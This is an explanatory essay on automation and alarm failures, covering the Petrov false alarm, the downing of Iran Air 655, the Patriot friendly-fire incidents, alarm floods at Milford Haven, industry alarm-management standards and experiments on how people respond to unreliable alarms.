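Stanislav Petrov was a lieutenant colonel on the night shift at a secret centre near Moscow that monitored the Soviet early-warning satellites. On 26 September 1983, the system reported a missile launch from a base in Montana, followed by four more. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he had about ten minutes to assess the warning. He reported it as a false alarm. Investigators later found that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as missile launches.

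Petrov gave two main reasons for judging the warning false. His briefings had taught him that an American attack would be massive, and the warning showed only five missiles. Soviet ground radars also showed nothing. Neither reason was conclusive, because an enemy might not attack in the expected way, and the lack of a radar track means little in the first minutes, before a missile rises above the radar's horizon. Petrov called his decision partly an educated guess.

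He knew the system unusually well for an operator, because his main job was improving its software and he worked regular shifts to keep up with how it behaved. The system had entered Soviet service before it was fully ready. Its designers were proud that computers assessed the warnings instead of people. An ordinary watchkeeper who knew only the official description might have found it harder to disagree with the system's warnings.

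Petrov's story is reasonably well documented, but much of the detail comes from him. The incident stayed secret until Yuri Votintsev, a former commander of Soviet missile defence, disclosed it in the early 1990s. The journalist David Hoffman later interviewed Petrov and compared his recollections with other material. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Soviet nuclear forces who helped Hoffman with some of that material, wrote on his site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) that there is no reason to doubt Petrov's account. A semi-official Russian history also mentions a serious false alarm that year, but dates it to July, perhaps in error. Petrov left little written evidence from that night, and the investigators criticised him for not recording events as they happened.

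The claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is much weaker. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher levels would assess it before anyone decided what to do. Podvig argues that the Soviet Union did not launch missiles on a warning alone. In the worst case, its leaders would have issued a preliminary command that prepared the forces to retaliate, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Petrov had the authority to advise and used it well, but he could not launch the missiles or, by himself, stop someone else from launching them.

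### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The airport also served military aircraft, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The cruiser shot the airliner down seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people aboard.

Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft and ships at once and can guide missiles to them. Aegis did not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to judge the type themselves. One clue was the aircraft's transponder, which answers a radio query with a code. Airliners answer in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use. Mode II is for military aircraft.

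The Navy's inquiry compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered (US Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, 1988). The times below are in Greenwich Mean Time and the distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New aircraft at 47 miles, with a Mode III code | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
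| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, climbing | The identification supervisor had checked the airline timetable |
| 06:49 | About 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship began radio warnings |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only Mode III | The supervisor reported a Mode II code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship told headquarters it would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away |
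| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, climbing | The captain held his fire; an operator recalled reporting a descent |
| 06:53 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet, 382 knots | The captain heard that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, and decided to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet at launch | Two missiles left the ship; several operators later remembered a height of about 7,800 feet |

The tapes showed an airliner climbing normally inside its assigned air corridor, but the crew had come to believe it was a fighter diving at the ship.

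The first mistake probably came from a separate device for querying transponders. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas, but the device did not follow it automatically. He had to move the area it covered by hand, and he left it around the airport for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the Mode II code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The reading may have been accurate but misinterpreted, as with the pressuriser gauge at Three Mile Island.

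The false descent is harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, repeatedly announced falling altitudes while his console should have shown rising ones. The inquiry suggested that he might have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Navy medical specialists offered another explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they already expect. The airliner did pass through the remembered height of 7,800 feet, but only as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

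A third possibility is that the crew confused the numbers the system used to identify aircraft. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, writes that the captain asked about the airliner using its original number, 4474, after the system had given it a new one. By then the old number belonged to an American jet descending towards its carrier. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, also considers whether confusion over numbers contributed. The inquiry found that no other aircraft had shared the airliner's new number, but this does not exclude a mistake over the old one. The inquiry's timeline shows an operator briefly selecting 4474 when the aircraft with that number was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. One crewman remembered the airliner flying at 445 knots, about 60 knots faster than its actual speed.

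Correct altitudes were available on the small displays at individual consoles, but the big screens in front of the captain, William Rogers, did not show altitude. He was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on his air-warfare adviser, who had a small display in front of him. The adviser did not check it, and told the inquiry that he had trusted people he knew to be reliable. The crew trusted one another over the correct data on their displays, so their mistake was not the one later called automation bias.

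Rogers had also weakened a check within the crew by moving his most experienced air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, which left a less experienced one running the team that supplied the information. At 06:51 another officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. According to Cox, the person the team asked to check the flight schedule overlooked the flight because the room was dark, the airliner was 27 minutes late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

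The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain, David Carlson, saw that the aircraft was climbing steadily and showed no sign of a fighter's radar. Cox writes that Carlson judged it to be an airliner but assumed that Vincennes had better information and did not tell Rogers. Headquarters had no live data link to check Rogers's reports, but approved the engagement on the condition that he first warn the aircraft.

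Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time one of the ship's guns jammed, and the crew turned the ship to use another, so sharply that books and equipment fell from the desks. He had full authority to shoot. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the Navy had made clear to captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first.

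NORAD officers treated the lack of radar detections as evidence against an attack, but on Vincennes, the lack of radar emissions from the aircraft did not rule out an F-14, because a fighter can fly with its radar off. The pilot's failure to answer the ship's warnings seemed hostile, although the inquiry thought he was probably not monitoring the emergency frequency. An attacker could also have flown in an airline corridor as a disguise. Few observations could have convinced the crew that the aircraft was harmless. The most useful was that it was climbing, but the captain had been told it was descending.

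The inquiry concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had and recommended no discipline. It also found that Aegis had performed excellently, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought the last false report of a descent might have been pivotal, and he issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that that report alone would have changed the decision. He recommended cancelling the censure, and the defence secretary ordered it withdrawn. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gun battle, but he also recommended redesigning the displays so that commanders could pick out vital information more easily.

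The Navy's critics asked why Rogers was in a position that left him so little time. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reports on an article in which Carlson wrote that the cruiser was nicknamed "Robo Cruiser" and was not known for restraint. A case study published by the US Naval Institute describes an earlier confrontation, after which headquarters ordered Vincennes to back off and observe. Cox adds that Rogers had entered Iranian territorial waters while pursuing the gunboats, which the inquiry's first public version omitted. Crowe initially told the press that the ship had been in international waters, but later admitted this was wrong.

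These criticisms suggest that the inquiry took the shortage of time too much for granted, though they do not show that Rogers knowingly fired at an airliner. The aircraft's speed left him only a few minutes to decide, but he had helped create the conditions for that decision by choosing to close with the gunboats near a busy airport.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that can shoot down both aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies objects partly by how they fly. In semi-automatic mode it recommends a target and a crew member must approve the launch, while in automatic mode it fires unless someone stops it. The designers wanted the automatic mode because ballistic missiles leave crews little time to react.

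During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed it was heading for them and had about a minute to act. They queried the aircraft's transponder, received no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. It also criticised the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile as too broad, because it covered weapons from all over the world. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which limited the crew's access to information from other units. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little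 practice in recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Shortly afterwards, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar was targeting his aircraft. He fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, and damaged it without injuring anyone. Like the Tornado's attackers, he had mistaken a friendly system for an immediate threat.

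On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US defence official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that commanders had kept the launchers on standby to prevent another accident. When a missile seemed to be approaching, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so this allowed it to fire. The officer, who had the authority to prevent a launch, did not realise that the order would lead to one.

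In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that Patriot had engaged all nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and had probably destroyed them all. But coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the same skies, so crews had to be very good at recognising friendly aircraft. The board found that the transponder system for identifying these aircraft had performed poorly and that batteries lacked good links to other sensors. It also criticised Patriot's operating method, which was largely automatic and taught crews to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new displays, software and training.

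John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, doubted that the crews had ever had much control. He found that the Army had treated automation as a reason to require less expertise, although crews needed more of it to judge when the computer was wrong. Training relied too heavily on routine drills, and the Army often moved people to other jobs before they became experts. Testers had known since the 1980s that the system misclassified aircraft, but crews went to war without a good understanding of when to expect these errors.

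Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is in. The Tornado case supports this conclusion. A person approved the launch, so the crew was in the loop by the usual definition, but they had little information beyond the classification they were supposed to check. More training might have made them suspicious, but the Tornado's transponder would still have been faulty, and they would still have lacked communications equipment.

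### USS Gettysburg

More experience with Aegis did not eliminate such accidents. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from Houthi attacks in the Red Sea, shot down an F/A-18 returning to the carrier. Both crew members ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second F/A-18 and narrowly missed. Gettysburg's crew had mistaken both aircraft for anti-ship cruise missiles.

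The US Navy published its investigation in December 2025. It was harsher on the cruiser's captain than the Vincennes inquiry had been, and found that his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. He had lost situational awareness, and his crew had not helped him regain it. The Navy also blamed the cruiser's limited opportunities to train with the rest of the carrier's group, poor cohesion within the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", its term for crew members intervening firmly when they believe a commander is making a mistake.

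## Alarm floods and alarm standards in process plants since 1994

Operators of refineries, chemical works and power stations may have to judge hundreds of alarms at once, because one fault can set off many of them, as happened at Three Mile Island. Most of these plants now follow alarm rules that stem largely from an explosion at a Welsh refinery in 1994.

### Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm started a fire at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven and disrupted several of its units. Operators shut down most of them but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into petrol and lighter products. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated what followed and published its report in 1997.

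During the upset, the outlet valve of the debutaniser, a column that separates butane from petrol, closed and stuck shut. The control room's display showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the column and could leave only through the pressure-relief system, which led to the flare, where a refinery burns off unwanted gas. A drum in the flare line was meant to catch liquid before it reached the flame, but the drum filled. Liquid surged into pipework designed for gas, and a pipe at the drum's outlet broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and drifted until they reached an ignition source at 13.23. The explosion injured 26 people and killed none.

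A high-level alarm on the flare drum went off at 12.56. As far as the investigators could establish, nobody saw it in the 27 minutes before the explosion.

The control system had about 2,040 configured alarms, and 87 percent of them, nearly 1,800, were high priority, so the priority label was almost useless for deciding which alarm to answer first. HSE describes a barrage of alarms lasting five hours. In the last 10.7 minutes the two operators received 275, one every 2.3 seconds, or about 257 in ten minutes. That count comes from the only alarm journal that survived, so it may be incomplete. If the 275 had the same mix of priorities as the whole system, about 239 were high priority, and even an operator who ignored the rest would have had a new one every 2.7 seconds.

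The operators had twenty-seven minutes, far more than the Patriot crews had, and the flare drum's alarm was correct, but they had no practical way to find it. They also had no screen comparing how much liquid was entering each part of the plant with how much was leaving. Such a screen might have exposed the shut valve without any alarm. The investigators also blamed the company for modifying the system that pumped out the flare drum without working out all the consequences, and staff for trying to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

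Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes three HSE recommendations. Operators should be able to tell safety-critical alarms from the rest, they should have no more alarms than they can effectively monitor, and "ultimate plant safety should not rely on operator response to a ..."

The operator still has a job under this last recommendation. In the usual arrangement, which Foord describes in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing*, an alarm sounds first so that the operator can correct the problem and keep the plant producing. If the operator doesn't correct it, a trip (an automatic emergency shutdown) makes the plant safe. On a fuel tank, the alarm might sound at 89 percent full and a separate switch might close a second valve at 96 percent. If the operator misses the alarm, the plant loses some production, but the tank doesn't overflow. The switch needs its own sensor in case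 the alarm's sensor fails.

### The survey that followed

HSE commissioned a survey to learn how other plants managed their alarms. Bransby and Jenkinson (1998) surveyed chemical and power plants through site visits and questionnaires, according to Honeywell's *Synopsis* of an engineering colloquium, and reported the results in *Alarming performance*. They concluded that the refinery's problems were widespread and preventable.

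Their full report opens with a story, which Foord reprints, about a fictional operator called Reg. A scaffolder slips and cuts off the air supply to a valve, and Reg's reactor shuts down. For 20 minutes alarms arrive at more than 30 a minute, a slightly higher rate than at Milford Haven. Reg silences them without reading them, because he is using his screens to keep the rest of the plant running. When things calm down he skims eight pages of alarms, more than half of them high priority, and misses one in the middle of the fifth page for a high level in a surge tank. Gas escapes and ignites. Bransby and Jenkinson invented the people and the plant, but they based Reg's use of alarms on events that plants had reported to them and on one shutdown that someone had observed.

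Reg behaves sensibly for most of the story, since reading 600 messages would not have helped him save the plant. Bransby and Jenkinson wrote that "the alarm system is installed to make things happen inside the operator's head", but Reg's system mostly makes him press a button. They also found that sites very rarely had a written response for every alarm, with the exception of a nuclear power station.

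Computers had made alarms easy to add. Until the 1970s each alarm needed its own place on a control panel, and somebody had to justify the space and the wiring. ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021), a presentation by a company that sells control systems, contrasts this with modern systems, in which an engineer can add an alarm with a click. The old panels also showed everything at once, so operators could recognise a fault by the pattern of lights, whereas a screen shows only part of the plant at a time.

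Engineers used the new freedom to add large numbers of alarms. Foord describes a Mediterranean gas platform with 6,000 alarms, half of them in the top priority. A North Sea oil platform had 2,837, excluding fire and gas alarms, and 189 of them were emergency alarms. Its operators found the system a distraction. He writes that a nuclear submarine has only about 30 alarms, for conditions that could kill people or sink the vessel, and that its crew treats thousands of other deviations as warnings. A submarine's designers may find it easier than a refinery's to agree on what counts as a disaster, but a refinery's operators cannot take in more messages than a submarine's crew can.

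### Definitions and targets

In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, turned the survey's findings into a guide known as EEMUA 191, now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation published an American standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published an international standard, IEC 62682, in 2014, now in its second edition, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022).

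ABB points out that companies can comply with the IEC standard but cannot claim to comply with EEMUA 191, because it is guidance with no mandatory requirements. Atkinson's *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (2015) notes that HSE nevertheless endorsed the guide in a foreword and warned that inspectors might look for evidence of its principles at a plant. Since 2015, European law has required sites with major hazards to cover alarm management in their safety systems.

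IEC 62682 defines an alarm as a sound or visible signal that alerts the operator to an equipment malfunction, a process deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". The older EEMUA definition that ABB quotes lacks those last words, although the guide elsewhere calls for every alarm to have a defined response. This requirement excludes many signals, such as a message that a pump has stopped on schedule, which may be worth recording but needs no action from the operator. EEMUA's current edition has separate categories for such messages.

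The best-known targets limit how many alarms one operator receives in ten minutes. Reising and Montgomery (2005) list EEMUA's ratings in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* and add their own for two ranges that EEMUA left unrated (2 to 5 alarms in normal running and 10 to 20 after an upset).

| Alarms in ten minutes | As an average in normal running | After a major upset |
|---|---|---|
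| Fewer than 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5 to 10 | Likely over-demanding | Should be manageable, but difficult if several need a complex response |
| 10 to 20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
| 20 to 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
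| More than 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Excessive; the operator will very likely stop using the system |

An alarm flood begins when alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle, commonly ten in ten minutes. It ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes, according to *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre. The normal target of one alarm every ten minutes is much stricter because it gives the operator time to assess the situation, correct it and see the process recover before the next alarm.

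EEMUA had few measurements to go on when it chose the figure of ten. Critics asked whether it was realistic, and Reising and two colleagues tested it in 2004 using video of operators handling upsets in a simulator. They estimated that an alarm took about 49 seconds on average, based on how often the operators made each kind of response and how long it took. Earlier workload research suggested that people should be busy for no more than about 80 percent of the available time. Dividing 49 by 0.8 gives 61 seconds per alarm, or roughly ten alarms in ten minutes. At that pace, two operators would have needed more than two and a quarter hours to handle the 275 alarms at Milford Haven.

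The calculation supports the target as an average, but alarms do not arrive evenly and some take far longer than others to resolve. An operator could silence nine trivial alarms in a minute and then spend an hour on the tenth. The average also counts related alarms as separate problems, although twenty alarms with one obvious cause may be easier to handle than five with different causes. A later section covers queueing, which partly explains what happens when requests arrive faster than someone can deal with them.

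Priorities are supposed to help the operator choose what to do first. The standards recommend that about 80 percent of alarms be low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. EEMUA allows about 20 more that are critical to safety. It also gives maximum rates, which Foord lists as fewer than ten low-priority alarms an hour, two medium-priority an hour and five high-priority a shift. With an eight-hour shift, these limits add up to 12.6 alarms an hour, or just over two every ten minutes, which is around the upper limit of what EEMUA calls manageable.

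The ISA and IEC standards also set a target that the alarm system be in flood for less than 1 percent of the time, which is 7.2 hours in a 30-day month. A plant whose only flood that month lasted five hours, as at Milford Haven, would meet this target. But it would exceed the separate limit of ten alarms in any ten minutes, so managers who report only the percentage could miss the period when the operators most needed help.

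### Reducing the number of alarms

Rationalisation means deciding which alarms a plant should have and recording why. In the IEC's list of stages, a team first justifies each alarm and chooses its setpoint, the reading at which it sounds. The team then gives the alarm a priority and a class, reviews the results, removes rejected alarms and documents its decisions. Classes group alarms that need similar treatment, such as extra testing for those that protect against major accidents. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends a team with a facilitator and experts from several disciplines, with advice from the operators.

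Suppose one pump is filling ten fuel tanks when it fails. The pump's alarm sounds, and each tank sets off three more, for low flow, low pressure and filling behind schedule. This single fault gives the operator 31 alarms within a minute or two.

The team first asks what the operator should do about each alarm. A late filling doesn't require action within minutes, so the team turns those ten alarms into log entries, which leaves 21. Low flow and low pressure in a pipe require the same check, so the team keeps each pipe's flow alarm and rejects its pressure alarm, which leaves 11. Ten of these are low-flow alarms that sound because the pump has stopped. The team programs the system to suppress them while the pump is off, so the operator receives only the pump alarm. If the pump is running and the flow to a single tank falls, that tank's alarm still sounds, because the low flow may mean a blockage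 or a leak.

The high-level alarm needs a better setpoint. Each tank holds 1,000 cubic metres and fills at 10 cubic metres a minute, and the independent trip acts at 96 percent. The operator needs four minutes to notice the alarm, check it and press the button, and the valve takes three more to close. Another 70 cubic metres flow in during those seven minutes, so the alarm must sound at 890 cubic metres, or 89 percent, for the operator to stop the filling before the trip does. At 95 percent it would sound one minute before the trip, which Foord says is a common fault. Setting an alarm too low is also a mistake. At BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005, a high-level alarm was set below the level the column normally reached during start-up, so operators could not tell from the alarm whether the level was dangerous.

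An alarm's priority depends on how bad the consequences would be and how long the operator has to prevent them. An overflow could cause an explosion within minutes, so the high-level alarm is high priority. A stopped pump only causes a delay, so its alarm is low priority. An alarm for an unexplained loss of flow is medium priority.

If ripples in one tank push its reading back and forth across the 89 percent alarm level every 15 seconds, that sensor alone generates 40 alarms in ten minutes, enough for a flood. The usual fix is a deadband, a gap between the level at which an alarm starts and the level at which it clears. If the alarm starts at 89 percent and clears only below 88, small ripples no longer set it off repeatedly. If the sensor is faulty, the operator can shelve the alarm, which silences it while a technician repairs the sensor. The system brings the alarm back after a set time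 in case the operator forgets. While the alarm is shelved, somebody has to watch that tank another way or stop filling it.

Engineers call alarms that repeat often and needlessly "bad actors". The IChemE Safety Centre suggests that an existing plant start with these, since removing a few can make a large difference. When alarm priorities are badly wrong throughout a plant, as at Milford Haven, it advises a full review, because changing them one at a time can make matters worse. A team can test its proposals by applying them to the alarms from the past month or year and counting how many would have remained.

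This kind of work removes duplicates and noise, but if the system wrongly registers the pump as off, the suppression rule will withhold the low-flow alarms while fuel pours from a broken pipe. Such errors happen in the same upsets that cause alarm floods, as at Milford Haven, where a valve was shown as open when it was shut.

### How many plants meet the targets

Reising and Montgomery compared data from 37 operator consoles with EEMUA's targets. Refining and petrochemical companies, mainly in North America, supplied one to four months of data for each console.

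About a third of the consoles met the target for normal running, and roughly another quarter fell in the "manageable" band. The consoles averaged 2.3 alarms every ten minutes, compared with about five in the earlier HSE survey. Performance was much worse during upsets, when no console stayed within ten alarms in every ten-minute period. Two never exceeded 20, while 24 of the 37 had at least one period with more than 100.

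The sample probably makes the industry look better than it was, because companies found it easier to supply data from their better consoles. The figures for normal running are biased the other way, because the monthly averages included upsets that the companies could not filter out. Reising and Montgomery also could not match the peaks to particular upsets, so the two best consoles may have had excellent alarm systems or just a few quiet months. The data show that the target for normal running was achievable, but they give little reason to think the one for upsets was.

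To explain why some consoles did better, Reising and Montgomery looked at features including the number of alarms, the complexity of the plant and how often managers checked the rates. No single feature had much influence, and a combination of them accounted for only a little over half of the variation. They concluded that there was no "silver bullet" and recommended continuous measurement and improvement.

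The figures date from the early 2000s, and more recent assessments by practitioners are not encouraging. Foord reports that organisations almost always say they have too many alarms when asked, but almost never train operators to deal with the excess. In 2021 ABB described most of the systems it saw as "Reactive at best and often Overloaded", the two worst of four grades. These are consultants' impressions, and a company called in to repair alarm systems will see more bad ones than good. ABB also reports an improvement at an Egyptian gas plant, where alarms fell from 400 to 8 per ten minutes and shutdowns from 25 to 6 a year. An average of 8 would still count as likely over-demanding in normal running.

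Counting alarms does not reveal whether they help. For that, EEMUA recommends a questionnaire in which operators rate each alarm on a five-step scale, from one that made them act to one that was a nuisance. Atkinson tested whether operators agree in their ratings. He gave 13 of them the same 28 alarms in a simulator, and another exercise produced usable ratings of 23 alarms from six operators. He measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

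*α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>*

where *D<sub>o</sub>* is the disagreement observed and *D<sub>e</sub>* the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and ratings no better than chance give 0. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The two exercises gave 0.18 and 0.20.

The operators had similar training and saw the same alarms in the same order, so differences between plants cannot explain the result. The questionnaire comes with few instructions, so some operators may have understood its categories differently. Atkinson thought the questionnaire might be fixable. For now, a plant can measure fairly precisely how many alarms its operators receive, but has only a poor way to find out which ones they need.

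### The cost of silencing alarms

On 20 April 2010, gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, and many gas alarms went off at once on the bridge. The officer on duty was supposed to assess them and sound the general alarm, which would tell the crew to prepare to evacuate. Atkinson writes that the alarms overwhelmed the officer, who had 18 months' experience. The gas exploded before anyone sounded the general alarm, and eleven people died.

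The rig could have sounded the general alarm automatically, but Mike Williams, its chief electronics technician, told a federal inquiry that July that the alarm had been "inhibited". The detectors still reported gas to the bridge but could no longer set off the general alarm by themselves. Williams said the rig's managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. Transocean, which owned the rig, answered that manual control was normal practice and kept a minor local alarm from waking the whole crew.

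Both explanations describe a real problem, since people who are repeatedly woken by false alarms may stop responding to them. But inhibiting the alarm also meant that a person had to approve the general warning just when they had the most other signals to understand. A designer could have made the general alarm partly automatic, so that it sounded on its own when several detectors agreed or when nobody answered the first detector's alarm within a minute. It is uncertain whether an earlier alarm would have saved any of the eleven people who died, several of whom were working close to the well.

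The first Channel Tunnel fire, in 1996, involved a similar precaution against false alarms. Foord writes that the fire alarm procedure required operators to check first that the alarm was not false. This check contributed to a significant delay before the driver of the burning train learned of the fire, and investigators recommended removing it. Too few operators were on duty to carry out the rest of the procedure quickly, because managers had set staffing levels for normal operation.

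People can also disable an alarm without knowing it. In 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot north of London, causing a huge explosion. According to Foord, staff already knew that the tank's level gauge was unreliable. The last defence was an independent high-level trip of a new design, which moved into its test position unless someone locked it correctly. Nobody at the site had realised this, so the tank had neither a working alarm nor a working trip.

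At a plant handling liquefied natural gas, operators had to reset each alarm by hand before it could sound again. They deliberately left irritating alarms unreset, which suppressed them without any record or approval. This is an understandable response to a bad alarm, but the next shift might not know that the alarm was suppressed.

The standards are meant to keep suppression visible. ABB's list of targets includes fewer than 30 shelved alarms and none suppressed without authorisation. EEMUA's current edition has a section on who may authorise suppression and an example of a hazard study, in which reviewers go through a plant's operating modes and then the alarms that its designers want to suppress. These checks add work to a method meant to reduce it, but one rule can hide a hundred alarms, so a mistake in the rule can do more damage than a mistake in a single alarm.

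### How much credit an operator earns

Companies that handle dangerous substances have to estimate how far each safeguard reduces the risk of an accident. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* explains how much risk reduction they may claim for an alarm and the operator who responds to it. The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a safeguard will fail when needed. A safeguard that fails one time in ten therefore reduces the risk by a factor of 10.

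A company may claim that what HSE calls a low-integrity alarm function reduces risk by a factor of up to 10. If a tank would otherwise overflow once in 20 years, the alarm and its operator can bring the estimate to once in 200. A company can claim a larger reduction, but HSE then classes the whole arrangement as a safety instrumented system, the category that includes automatic trips, and expects it to meet the more demanding standard for those systems.

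The claim covers the whole chain of sensor, alarm, operator and valve. Suppose that, when needed, the sensor fails 2 percent of the time, the alarm display 1 percent, the operator 10 percent and the valve 3 percent. If the failures are independent, the chain works with probability 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.97, or about 0.85. It fails about 15 percent of the time, so the risk reduction factor is only about 6.5. For the chain to reach a factor of 10, the operator could fail no more than about 4 percent of the time.

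HSE's guidance deliberately gives no figure for how reliable an operator is. Atkinson complains that safety studies often put the chance of failure at 0.1 without real justification. The number is convenient because it gives a tenfold reduction in risk, but an operator who answers nine alarms in ten on a quiet day may do much worse in a flood. It is also doubtful that the operator's reliability is independent of the fault, since the same fault may both require a response and cause the flood that prevents it. A company that credits two alarms with a tenfold reduction each would calculate a hundredfold reduction overall, but if the same person has to answer both, one flood can make both fail.

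The credit should also depend on how much time operators have to respond. Foord notes that EEMUA sets no minimum and that companies choose their own, while the nuclear power industry allows operators at least 30 minutes. Under the nuclear industry's rule, the flare-drum alarm at Milford Haven would have received no credit even if someone had seen it, because it sounded only 27 minutes before the explosion.

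## Experiments on how people respond to automated advice and alarms

Psychologists have tried to measure how people respond to automated alarms and advice, which a company is predicting when it assumes its operators will answer nine alarms in ten. They have found that people can trust an automated system too much or too little. People who trust it too much may check it too little because it has usually worked (automation complacency) or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong (automation bias). Too little trust can lead people to ignore warnings or advice that would have helped, which researchers call disuse, or algorithm aversion when the advice comes from a computer program.

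Recent writing about AI has focused on excessive trust. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that such trust erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. But operators also lose control when they learn to ignore a system, which happens easily when the events it is meant to detect are rare.

### Why most warnings of rare events are false

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is true. Let *H* be the share of real events that a detector signals, *F* the share of harmless cases that it also signals, and *p* the share of all cases that are real events. Then

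*P(real event | alarm) = Hp / (Hp + F(1 − p))*

Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of real events and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of harmless cases, and that one case in 10,000 is a real event. A million cases then include 100 real events, and the detector signals 99 of them. It also gives 9,999 false alarms, which is 1 percent of the 999,900 harmless cases. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1 percent, are true.

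A detector can therefore be very accurate and still be wrong almost every time it sounds. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that this happens even with very sensitive detectors set to very strict thresholds.

The threshold is the amount of evidence a detector requires before it sounds. Raising it reduces false alarms but causes more misses. The detector in the example has a sensitivity *d′* of about 4.65, far better than the human watcher with a *d′* of 2 in the earlier example. If the designer moves the threshold without improving the sensitivity, a million cases produce these results:

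| False-alarm rate | Real events missed, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Fewer than 1 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 18 | 100 | 45% |

At the strictest setting, the detector misses 18 real events and more than half of its alarms are still false. Requiring agreement from a second, equally good detector with independent errors would do better, leaving about 100 false alarms and missing only two real events. The NORAD officers who compared satellite and radar data made this kind of check.

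Designers of safety equipment usually accept many false alarms because missing a fire is far worse than checking for one that isn't there. At the 1 percent setting, an operator makes 102 checks for each real event found. If catching that event saves more than 102 checks cost, investigating every alarm is worthwhile, even though about 99 percent are false. This calculation assumes that the operator will keep investigating every alarm.

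### How people answer unreliable alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, interrupted 138 students with alarms during a demanding hand-eye task. In different conditions 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true, and their colours and sounds suggested different degrees of urgency. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability. For example, they answered roughly three-quarters of the alarms when three-quarters were true. The other 10 percent used an all-or-nothing strategy.

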